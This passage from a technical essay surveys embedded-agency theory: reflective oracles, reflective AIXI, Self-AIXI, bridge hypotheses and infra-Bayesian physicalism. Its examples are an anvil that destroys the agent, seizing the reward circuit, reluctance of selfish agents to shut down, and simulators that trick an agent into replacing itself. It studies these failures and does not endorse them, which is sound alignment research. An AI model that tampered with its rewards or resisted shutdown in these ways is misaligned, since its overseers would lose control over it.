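They also mention a mixture that weights each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts. It does at least as well as AIXI's mixture up to a constant, so it avoids the failure in the copying environment. But the hypothesis about the chip then gains no weight from predicting actions correctly, and gaining that weight was the reason for predicting actions.

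Joint AIXI can represent an alteration to itself. For example, a hypothesis may predict that a magnet on the chip will make the agent choose L instead of R. The decision rule doesn't use this forecast properly, because it still assumes that the agent will make the best choice at every later step. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the magnet works, and would choose R with probability 0.01 if it works and 0.99 if it is harmless. When the agent evaluates a plan that includes R near the magnet, its belief that the magnet works falls from 99 to 50 per cent, since 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.99. Joint AIXI has the same values as AIXI, which concern only the rewards in its percepts.

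### How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

A better approach is to make the hypotheses powerful enough to include the agent. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles for this purpose in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question gives a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The oracle follows these rules:

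- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, it answers 0.
- Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose at random.

The hard case is a machine that does the opposite of what an oracle predicts it will do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example. The machine queries an oracle, whose answers can be random, about whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if the oracle answers 0.

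| $q$ | Probability that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 | No |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Either | Yes |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The oracle can satisfy the rules only by answering with a fair coin toss. If the machine queried the oracle about a probability of 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

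Other machines allow several consistent answers. If a machine does whatever the oracle predicts, then $q=0$, $q=1/2$ and $q=1$ all satisfy the rules. So there are many reflective oracles, and an agent's expectations about itself can depend on which one the designer uses.

No reflective oracle is computable, but Leike and colleagues prove that one is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage $k$ it considers the first $k$ questions, rounds the probability of each answer to a multiple of $2^{-k}$, and runs the machines for $k$ steps. If a table breaks the rules, the algorithm rejects it and tries another. If no acceptable table extends the current one, it goes back a stage. It can go back to any given stage only finitely many times, so the tables converge to a reflective oracle.

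### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues use such an oracle to define a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses are machines that can consult the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that the mixture of these hypotheses belongs to the same class, and so does a policy that maximises expected reward. For two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values between 0 and 1, they construct a machine that outputs 1 with probability

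$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.9 and $\beta$ is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because both actions are optimal.

The agent can thus consider worlds that contain its own policy, or other agents as powerful as itself. Even a world that prints whichever bit the reflective predictor assigns the lower probability no longer causes a contradiction, because the predictor learns to give each bit the correct probability of 1/2.

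Reflective AIXI is limit computable because the oracle is, whereas Leike and Hutter proved that exact AIXI is not. Wyeth and Hutter think this makes reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Fallenstein and colleagues add that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict each other while uncertain about mathematical facts.

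Placing the agent within its own hypothesis class also doesn't protect it from a bad prior. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They give each player a dogmatic prior, under which it expects a bad outcome if it departs from a fixed policy. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time, although it would win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. It never tries this, so it never learns that the bad outcome it expects wouldn't happen.

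Reflective AIXI has a less obvious difficulty with death. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs for ever without output. When asked whether the probability of a 1 exceeds $p$, the oracle must answer 1 (yes) for any $p$ below 0.5 and 0 (no) for any $p$ above 0.7, but it may answer either way in between. Leike and colleagues use these answers to turn the semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure. The completed probability of a 1 is between 0.5 and 0.7, and a 0 gets the rest, so no missing probability is left to represent death.

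This removes AIXI's implicit way of representing an end. The program that simulates the laboratory stops printing when the anvil crushes the sensor, and AIXI's rule assigns that silence a value of 0. In reflective AIXI, the oracle fills the silence with percepts, and the rules don't determine which ones. With 100 steps left, dropping the anvil would be worth 100 under this program if the oracle filled in rewards of 1, and 0 if it filled in rewards of 0. Leaving the anvil alone would be worth 50.

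A designer can still give the agent an explicit death percept, but some program has to predict it at the right moment. The programs can't use the oracle to replace every missing percept with a death percept, because a reflective oracle can't decide in general whether a machine will halt. Reflective AIXI can therefore predict its destruction if it gives enough weight to hypotheses with a death state, but it can't do so from missing percepts alone.

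The agent can also predict damage to a machine that runs its policy. But in the version by Leike and colleagues, the agent's own actions are still inputs, and it still plans as if it will make the best choice at every later step. It may predict that a copy of itself is about to fail without expecting its own choices to get worse. It also still values only its rewards.

### Self-AIXI and the agent's doubts about its own policy

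Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. One mixture, $\psi$, predicts percepts, and another, $\zeta$, predicts the agent's actions. The agent chooses only its present action and uses $\zeta$ to forecast the rest. With $\gamma$ as the discount per step, it values action $a$ after history $h$ at

$$Q(ha)\;=\;\sum_e\psi(e\mid ha)\Bigl[r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q(haea')\Bigr]$$

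This formula averages over $a'$, where AIXI's takes the maximum. The agent can therefore expect to act badly later and account for that in its plans, like the realistic agent in the theorems on self-modification.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose that work in the corridor gives a reward of 0.6 per step. In a contaminated room, the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0, but radiation turns half of the robot's right actions into wrong ones. The robot has been in the room before and is planning its next ten steps.

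| Agent | Expected total in the room | Expected total in the corridor | Choice | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 10 | 6 | Room | About 5 |
| Self-predicting agent | About 5 | 6 | Corridor | 6 |

As with the magnet on the chip, AIXI records its failures as wrong actions, so it still plans to take the right action every time, but the self-predicting agent has learned that it takes the right action only half the time in that room.

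The same caution can keep the agent from doing something safe. In another example from Wyeth's essay, an agent wants to reach a neighbouring island. It swims well, but it could also choose to sink once in the water. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in because it assumes that it will make the best choice in the water. A self-predicting agent jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to swimming. If that probability starts at 0.4, the agent stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

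Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off. If a designer made the agent trust its later choices, it wouldn't take account of radiation. Catt and colleagues avoid the problem with an assumption called "reasonable off-policy", which Wyeth criticises for essentially assuming the conclusion. In the island example, the assumption amounts to knowing that the agent would swim if it jumped, although it never has.

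*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaces that assumption with exploration. Its version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with small probability $\tau$, and the paper proves that the agent's behaviour eventually comes close to optimal. With two actions and $\tau=0.1$, the agent takes its less preferred action on 5 per cent of steps, so it will eventually jump. If staying afloat then takes one decision, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong and sinking. Guarantees of this type compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. Once the agent has drowned, no policy does better, so the guarantee doesn't count drowning as a failure.

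### A policy class that contains the agent

Self-AIXI also needs a class of policies that includes its own, and Catt and colleagues don't construct one. This is a form of the grain of truth problem from game theory. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other players actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

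A small class of strategies can contain the best responses to all beliefs about its members, but lose this property when more strategies are added. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Their class consists of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, puts some best responses outside the class.

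In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. They write that the 2016 paper, which claimed a solution, did not formulate or prove the original version of the problem fully correctly. They apply the new class to Self-AIXI and obtain a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. All their results are limit computable.

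With this machinery, it matters surprisingly little whether the agent predicts its actions and percepts separately or jointly. Wyeth argues that the two distributions are equal up to a constant factor. An agent that starts by treating its actions as separate from the world can learn that they are connected, and one that starts with the joint distribution can learn that they are separate. Without the oracle, joint AIXI has no such guarantee.

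Wyeth calls the joint version self-reflective AIXI. If the environment, the agent's policy and the rule that corrupts its actions are all computable with the oracle, the agent learns to predict the history it experiences. If every action also keeps some fixed chance of occurring, its estimates of each action's value converge to the true values under corruption. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with almost complete trust in its own policy would act almost optimally, but he has marked the proof as broken because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take.

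Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI can predict changes to their own behaviour and take them into account. Predicting their own destruction is harder, because they use the same kind of oracle as reflective AIXI, and that oracle can predict percepts even when none would arrive. Both agents still value only reward, so predicting themselves better gives them no reason to avoid tampering with the reward circuit.

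### An agent made of bits on a tape

The constructions so far keep a separate stream of actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes that separation. It models the environment as a machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment reads and writes this tape like any other part of its memory and carries out all of the agent's computation.

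Let $\pi_1$ be the bits that the programmers put on the tape and $\pi_t$ the bits there at step $t$. The best agent is the initial string with the highest value, among strings no longer than $l$ bits:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of what the environment does to the tape, and $u$ is the utility function. The formula contains no actions or percepts, and it maximises only once, over the initial bits. After that, the laws of the environment determine what happens. The programmers, who are also part of the environment, make the only genuine choice.

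Their example is a survival agent in a cellular automaton. The agent is a block of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step while a pattern called its heart is intact. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose a glider has an even chance of arriving after ten of the agent's 100 steps. A block that does nothing keeps its heart for 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 steps on average. A block that builds a wall that stops nine gliders in ten keeps its heart for 95.5 steps on average. The formula selects the second block, even if nothing in that block represents gliders, walls or death.

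The calculation therefore includes the agent's destruction whether or not the agent can predict it. But immortalism can reappear in the programmers' beliefs. If $\rho$ leaves out gliders, both blocks are worth 100 and the programmers have no reason to prefer the wall. Orseau and Ring admit that they have little insight into $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

The agent can value things other than its inputs. The string $\pi_t$ can include the whole environment after the first step, so $u$ could count the live cells in the entire grid. This is the only construction in this group whose definition avoids preference solipsism, although the designer still has to write $u$.

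Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it "makes so few assumptions". The formula ranks programs without describing how the best one learns or plans. Orseau and Ring likewise leave self-reference to the best program, which handles it to whatever degree is optimal for its environment. They also show that general guarantees are hard to get once the environment can read the agent's code, because for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Their definition is more useful as a standard for comparing designs than as a guide to building one.

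### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) returns to predicting actions and percepts together. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each covering both the environment and the agent's own policy, including how the agent learns. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues developed the theory for settings with several learning agents, where each agent has to predict others that are predicting it.

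The agent's actions are evidence about other agents because similar agents tend to act alike. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a causal reasoner defects. But suppose the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. Its expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7. Against an exact copy, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

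Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. This is because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. For example, suppose the agent's program takes 100 bits and an instruction to run it twice takes another 10. If the agent treated the other player's program as independent of its own, it would give an exact copy a probability of about $2^{-100}$. The prior over universes gives a copy a probability of about $2^{-10}$, or one in a thousand.

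An agent's predictions provably converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is among its hypotheses. Reflective oracles can be used to construct a hypothesis class that meets this condition, because it includes every computable universe and the agents themselves. When several agents that meet the condition interact, they converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. The equilibrium is only subjective because an agent may keep false beliefs about histories that never occur.

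Since a universe describes the agent's policy, the agent can predict changes to its own behaviour. It may also learn about its own destruction by observing other machines. Suppose it has identified itself with one of two similar chips because the same short program predicts its own actions and that chip's. An anvil then crushes the other chip. A universe in which anvils stop both chips is likely to be shorter than one that makes an exception for the agent's chip. This would answer the earlier objection that an agent learns nothing about its own death by watching its twin die. But this argument extrapolates from results about similar policies, and it still depends on how the hypotheses represent the end of the agent's actions and percepts.

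The agent's values remain those of a reinforcement learner. It can know which chip computes its choices and still care only about the reward it receives.

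## Linking the agent's experience to a physical world

Even an agent that knows which chip computes its choices needs a rule for deriving its percepts from the physics of that chip. In most of the designs so far, each hypothesis contains its own rule, such as the rule that outputs the pulses on the sensor's wire. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should form beliefs, given that it is a physical process like any other. One approach to this problem separates the description of the world from the rule that locates the agent's experience in that world.

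### One world with two bridges

A world hypothesis $W$ describes physical events, and the world it describes may or may not contain the agent. A bridge hypothesis $b$ specifies which of those events are the agent's percepts. After a history $h$, the agent gives the pair a weight proportional to

$$P(W)\cdot P(b\mid W)\cdot P(\text{percepts in }h\mid W,\,b,\,\text{actions in }h)$$

Suppose $W$ simulates a laboratory in which a lamp is on at odd steps and off at even steps. A photocell under the lamp sets a memory cell in the agent's chip to 1 when it detects light and to 0 otherwise. The memory bridge identifies the agent's percept with the bit in this cell, while the light bridge identifies it with the presence of light at the photocell's position. After step 4, the engineers unplug the photocell, and the memory cell stays at 0.

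| Step | Lamp | Percept under the memory bridge | Percept under the light bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Off | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | On | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Off | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | On | 0 | 1 |

If the light bridge is 5 bits shorter, it starts with 32/33 of the weight. At step 5 the agent receives a 0, which rules out the light bridge. The agent doesn't have to change its beliefs about lamps or wires, because both bridges use the same world program.

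If an anvil crushes the chip, the lamp still shines on the same place, so before the test the agent would have put the chance of its own end at only 1/33, or 3 per cent. That is too low to stop it from dropping the anvil in the earlier laboratory example. After the test, it expects no percepts once the chip is gone, because the memory bridge has nothing left to read.

However, a mixed bridge could read the memory cell while the cell exists and then switch to the light. This bridge also passes the test, and no damage that the agent survives can rule it out. Only the prior over bridges can make it improbable, and that prior is the main thing still missing. If the designer sets $P(b\mid W)=2^{-\ell(b)}$, the pair $(W,b)$ gets the same weight as a single program of the combined length, so separating the two has no effect by itself.

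### Why length is a poor guide to bridges

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explain what goes wrong when an agent assigns lower prior probability to bridges that take more bits to specify. Physics describes things like quantum fields, and a bridge that translates them into pixel values is probably longer than the laws of physics themselves. A bridge to a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as a bridge to a robot, so the agent starts out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

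Solomonoff's method can learn a thousand-bit rule after roughly a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, which one could consider a small number. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may make many more. For example, an agent that can find an $n$-digit password only by trial and error needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts.

Some strange hypotheses are also short when they can refer to percepts. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis that the strength of electromagnetism changes whenever all the pixels are black needs only a short extra clause, perhaps 20 bits, if the clause can refer to pixels. In the language of physics, the same clause would have to describe the camera, which might take thousands of bits. Separating the world from the bridge keeps the clause out of the physics, but the bridge could still contain a clause that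 switches to other events when the pixels go black.

Deliberate deception is a more dangerous case. Intelligent beings in some hypothetical universe might simulate the agent's surroundings and write the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of a few electrons. If their universe takes 40 more bits to specify than the real one but its bridge takes 100 fewer, the agent favours the simulation by $2^{60}$ to 1, or about a billion billion to one. The simulators could predict everything correctly until a chosen moment, then predict disaster unless the agent replaces itself with a program they prefer, and the agent would discover the error only after the replacement. Vanessa Kosoy credits Paul Christiano with identifying this problem in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), and says that it seems absurd at first but becomes more convincing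 with thought.

### The updateless proposal

In a comment on Bensinger's essays, Wei Dai suggested that updateless decision theory, which he had proposed, already solved the problem. The theory starts from the observation that logical facts have physical consequences. For instance, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it. The output of an agent's algorithm on a given input is also a logical fact, and it has consequences wherever a physical system runs the algorithm.

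The agent can therefore consider what would happen in all the worlds it cares about if its algorithm gave one output rather than another. It has to judge which physical systems run the algorithm, but an intelligent agent has to make such judgements about ordinary computers anyway. Wei Dai concluded that the agent doesn't need special bridge hypotheses about its experiences.

In the version that Yudkowsky discusses, the agent chooses a complete map $\pi$ from sensory inputs to actions:

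$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\sum_W P(W)\;U\bigl(W\text{ if the algorithm computes }\pi\bigr)$$

The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't revise $P(W)$ as inputs arrive. It chooses in advance how to respond to each one.

Another commenter explained why this should fix both faults. The agent's preferences concern the worlds themselves, so there is no reward channel to seize. Suppose that $U$ counts scientific discoveries, and that the agent makes 50 if it leaves the anvil and its circuits alone. If its algorithm outputs "drop the anvil", the chip breaks and the world contains no discoveries. Seizing the reward circuit also produces none. The agent rejects both actions without needing to predict its later experiences.

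This argument seems right if the agent's world models are accurate and its utility function is good. It avoids the dispute over halting programs, since a world still has a value after the agent's percepts stop. But the formula assumes that the agent can work out what each world would be like if its algorithm computed $\pi$.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky granted that updateless decision theory might solve part of the problem, but not all of it. The theory doesn't specify the prior over worlds, exactly how the agent identifies the processes in a world that are equivalent to its own computation, or how it can reason about a world too large to simulate atom by atom. Ideally, the agent would recognise its algorithm under any encoding of the inputs, but nobody has built a mathematical reasoner that can do this.

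Wei Dai agreed that the prior was an unsolved problem. He expected that a good theory of uncertainty about logical facts might also explain how to reason at several levels of description. He thought that reducing a problem to one researchers have to solve anyway counts as solving it. Yudkowsky thought this was like expecting the correct prior to follow from the axioms of probability. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or leads to an important insight.

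They also disagreed about sensors. Wei Dai imagined a preprocessor that converts sensory data into a fixed digital format and passes it to the algorithm, and he asked why the agent would need anything more. Yudkowsky asked in reply what happens when someone adds a sensor. A map from inputs to actions has two entries for a one-bit camera. Adding a one-bit microphone raises the number of possible inputs to four, and the old map doesn't specify an action for each of them. The designer could reserve spare bits in the format, but only for sensors that somebody had anticipated.

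Yudkowsky considered treating the upgraded agent as a successor that the old one builds, but this raises the earlier difficulty with agents that must prove their successors trustworthy. He found it more natural to give the agent a bridge hypothesis that can treat any event in its memory as an observation.

The choice of worlds can also cause an ontological crisis, for instance if the agent's models consist of quarks and it discovers that quarks have parts. One commenter suggested letting the agent consider every mathematically consistent universe, but conceded that this makes the utility function hard to specify, as it is for Mennen's agent.

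### Which computations the universe runs

One of Yudkowsky's questions was how an agent finds its own computation in a world, and infra-Bayesian physicalism gives a precise answer. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and judges each policy by its worst case over that set, as in the Choquet approach.

Kosoy explained to Filan why a set helps, using the example of an agent that sees one bit a day. The agent has a correct hypothesis about the even days but none about the odd days. A Bayesian agent that assumes the odd bits are fair coin tosses may be wrong, and this error can prevent it from learning the pattern on even days. A set that allows any behaviour on the odd days avoids this error. An agent that is part of its world always faces this situation, because it can't contain a full description of something larger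 than itself.

In this theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. A physical state $x$ describes the whole history of the universe. A computational universe $y$ assigns an output to every program under consideration, such as 63 to the program that multiplies 7 by 9. The agent may be uncertain about $y$ because it hasn't worked out what every program outputs. Beliefs about $x$ and $y$ depend on each other. For example, a calculator's display is a physical fact that reveals a program's output.

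The bridge transform takes such a belief and adds a set $\alpha$, which contains the computational universes that physics does not distinguish. A program is running if every member of $\alpha$ gives it the same output. In the simplest case, a hypothesis lists the pairs $(y,x)$ that it allows and assigns them no probabilities. The transform then allows the triple $(y,\alpha,x)$ if

$$y\in\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad(y',x)\text{ is allowed for every }y'\in\alpha$$

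For example, consider one program, whose output is 0 or 1, and one lamp.

| Hypothesis | Allowed pairs | Possible sets $\alpha$ | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows the output | (0, off), (1, on) | {0} or {1} | Yes |
| The lamp is always off | (0, off), (1, off) | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} | Perhaps |

Under the first hypothesis, $\alpha$ can't be {0, 1}, because if the lamp is off, an output of 1 would contradict the lamp's state. Under the second, the lamp is consistent with either output, so the program need not be running. But the transform also allows {0} and {1}, so the program could still be running.

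When the program's output affects the lamp only probabilistically, the answer is a matter of degree. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions. Here the distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the program is not running.

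Asking whether the universe is running a program makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. Kosoy notes that with an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, the transform treats more or less every program as running, for much the same reason that the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

### How the agent finds itself

The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history as input and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares the case where its program responds to the red room by lifting the left hand with the case where it responds by lifting the right. If the physical world would differ between these cases, the universe runs the program on that input, which is what it means for the agent to see a red room. The hypothesis can describe the world without giving the agent a special place in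 it, and it needs no separate rule linking the world to the agent's experience.

The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is harder to classify.

A simulator might also run the agent's program on false memories. If the agent treated its choices in such runs as its own responsibility, it could never rely on its memory and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its action after a history only if the universe also runs the program on the earlier stages of that history.

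The agent's values take the form of a loss function $L(y,\alpha)$, which depends on what programs output and which of them are running. Lower losses are better. For each policy $\pi$, the agent keeps the beliefs consistent with its program following $\pi$ and calculates

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)\;=\;\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[L(y,\alpha)\bigr]$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the set that the bridge transform produces. It then chooses the policy with the smallest result.

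### The anvil and the reward circuit

Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent as one whose loss depends only on the histories it experiences. The loss is based on the best history on which the universe runs the agent's program. If the universe doesn't run the program on any continuation of that history, the loss assumes the worst possible continuation.

Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the loss is 100 minus the total reward over 100 steps. In the laboratory, leaving the anvil alone gives a total reward of 50, so the loss is 50. If the agent drops the anvil at the start, the physical world no longer depends on what its program would do after the blow. The loss is then calculated from the worst continuation, which has a total reward of 0, so the loss is 100. The agent leaves the anvil alone because that gives the smaller loss.

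The agent would drop the anvil only if it expected something else to run its program after the blow. Kosoy and Appel consider a similar case, in which the agent's camera goes black forever, and estimate that adding such computations to the physics lengthens a hypothesis by about as many bits as the agent's source code contains. For a program of 10,000 bits, this would make immortalism negligible. The estimate is informal, but it addresses Rob's complexity argument directly, because a hypothesis now needs extra instructions to predict continued experience.

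The agent values death as the worst possible continuation of its life, as it did when the Choquet integral treated missing probability as ignorance. No life can be worse than death, so negative rewards don't make the agent suicidal. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. If the agent has several copies, the best-off copy determines the loss, so an agent with one comfortable copy has no reason to protect the others.

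Physicalism doesn't stop a selfish agent from seizing its reward circuit. Once the agent controls the circuit, the universe runs the agent's program on histories full of high rewards, which is what the agent wants. The theory solves the problem of unobserved rewards only if the designer chooses a loss function that concerns something besides the agent's own inputs, although *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) claims that it does so automatically.

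The theory lets a designer specify a concern for diamonds. The designer picks a theory of physics in which diamonds are well defined and assigns a lower loss if the universe runs the computation of a history that contains them. Displaying a picture of a diamond on a delusion box doesn't run that computation, so it doesn't lower the loss. All physicalist agents evaluate the same kind of object, whatever their sensors, so an agent with a new microphone can keep its old loss function.

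The agent has a different shortcut, however, because a physicalist sees no difference between a thing and a simulation of it, as Kosoy told Filan. In the earlier vault example, guarding the diamond preserves it with probability 0.9. If the agent is certain it can run a sufficiently detailed simulation of a vault with a diamond, it prefers the simulation, even though this is no use to an owner who wants to wear the diamond. Kosoy acknowledges that people may find this view objectionable, but she thinks it removes some philosophical puzzles about what is real.

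### The monotonicity principle

As the lamp example showed, the transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. The agent judges each policy by its worst case. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case is always that the program runs, and no policy the agent chooses can change that.

The monotonicity principle requires that the loss never rise when more programs run. A designer can write a loss function that breaks this rule, but Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will act as if it had one that obeys it. This substitute function gives each outcome the highest loss that the designer's function gives to any outcome in which at least the same programs run.

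Suppose that one program computes a happy life and another a life of suffering.

| Programs that run | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 8 |
| Happy life only | −10 | −2 |
| Suffering only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

The designer wanted the agent to prevent suffering, but in the last column suffering makes no difference, so the agent would give up nothing to stop it. The agent also can't prefer to end a life of suffering, because fewer computations would then run. For the same reason, the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a world with no connection to this one can never make things worse.

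The agent can still prefer one life to another. If it has room to run only one of the two programs, it chooses the happy life, with a loss of −2, over the life of suffering, with a loss of 8.

The principle comes from Kosoy and Appel's requirement that describing the world in more detail should narrow the agent's beliefs without contradicting them. For example, a hypothesis about people and tennis balls may turn out to be a coarse version of one about atoms. More detail can reveal more running programs. In Kosoy's example, something smaller than quantum fields might encode suffering people, and the agent can never rule this out.

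### Objections and replies

Kosoy and Appel call the principle odd, because people can imagine worlds that they would consider worse than nothing. They suggest four responses, in rough order of plausibility:

- People are not perfect physicalists. A theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe might describe their preferences better.
- The formalism is wrong. The authors know a cheap way to escape the principle but expect it to damage the agent's ability to learn.
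- Nobody can be certain what follows death, so someone who prefers death may be giving weight to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct and people should accept it.

The third response explains human preferences by bringing back a form of immortalism. Suppose death has the maximum loss of 100 and continuing a miserable life has a loss of 80. A person who assigns a probability of 0.3 to an afterlife with a loss of 20 expects a loss of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 from dying, and so prefers it to the loss of 80 from living. But many people who consider some lives worse than death don't expect an afterlife, so this explanation seems to rely on attributing a belief to them that they don't hold in order to save the theory.

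Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. They imagine an AI that has learned its user's loss function and applies it under the principle. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future even worse than that, but something must already have gone badly wrong for it to face that choice. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, although it would usually have no incentive to. They admit they may have overlooked other failures.

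*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem doesn't depend on physicalism. The argument assumes only that torturing a second perfect copy of a person adds less harm than torturing the first, with further copies adding less and less. In its example, an agent considers creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years so that a child gets an ice cream. Because the agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, but none of the child with the ice cream.

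For instance, suppose the harm from $N$ copies of the torture is $1{,}000\sqrt N$ and the ice cream is worth 1. If the agent assumes that a trillion copies already exist, one more adds only about 0.0005 to the harm, so it accepts the offer. If harm grew in proportion to the number of copies, the new torture would add 1,000 and the agent would refuse. The essay mentions this remedy but notes that infra-Bayesian physicalism would need reworking, because it assumes that harms to copies don't add up.

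Kosoy replied that the argument works only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical properties when their level of detail changes. She conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary. She also stressed that she was proposing research directions, not calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on these assumptions now.

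One commenter on the essay objected to worst-case reasoning more generally. Random changes usually make a city or a human body worse, so pessimism about the unknown is often sensible. But random changes would improve a minefield, since a meteorite strike may destroy some mines. The commenter proposed assuming that unknown influences push the world towards the result of pure chance, which can be better or worse than the present state. This would give an agent a reason to disrupt something designed to cause suffering, but the commenter hadn't worked out whether the theory's proofs would still hold.

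### A version without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. Among the possibilities the original transform allows, the new one starts from those in which physics reveals the least about computation. It then adds only what is needed to make the result a valid hypothesis. If the lamp is always off, the set $\alpha$ must now be {0, 1}, so the agent concludes that the program is not running.

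An agent of this kind can act on the losses in the designer's column of the table. It prefers the happy life alone to both lives, and no lives to the life of suffering. It can also try to predict a person's reaction to something terrible without simulating the person in detail, because the simulation would itself be a computation it wants to avoid. A designer could again make a selfish agent prefer death to a bad enough life, which the tripwire with negative rewards requires.

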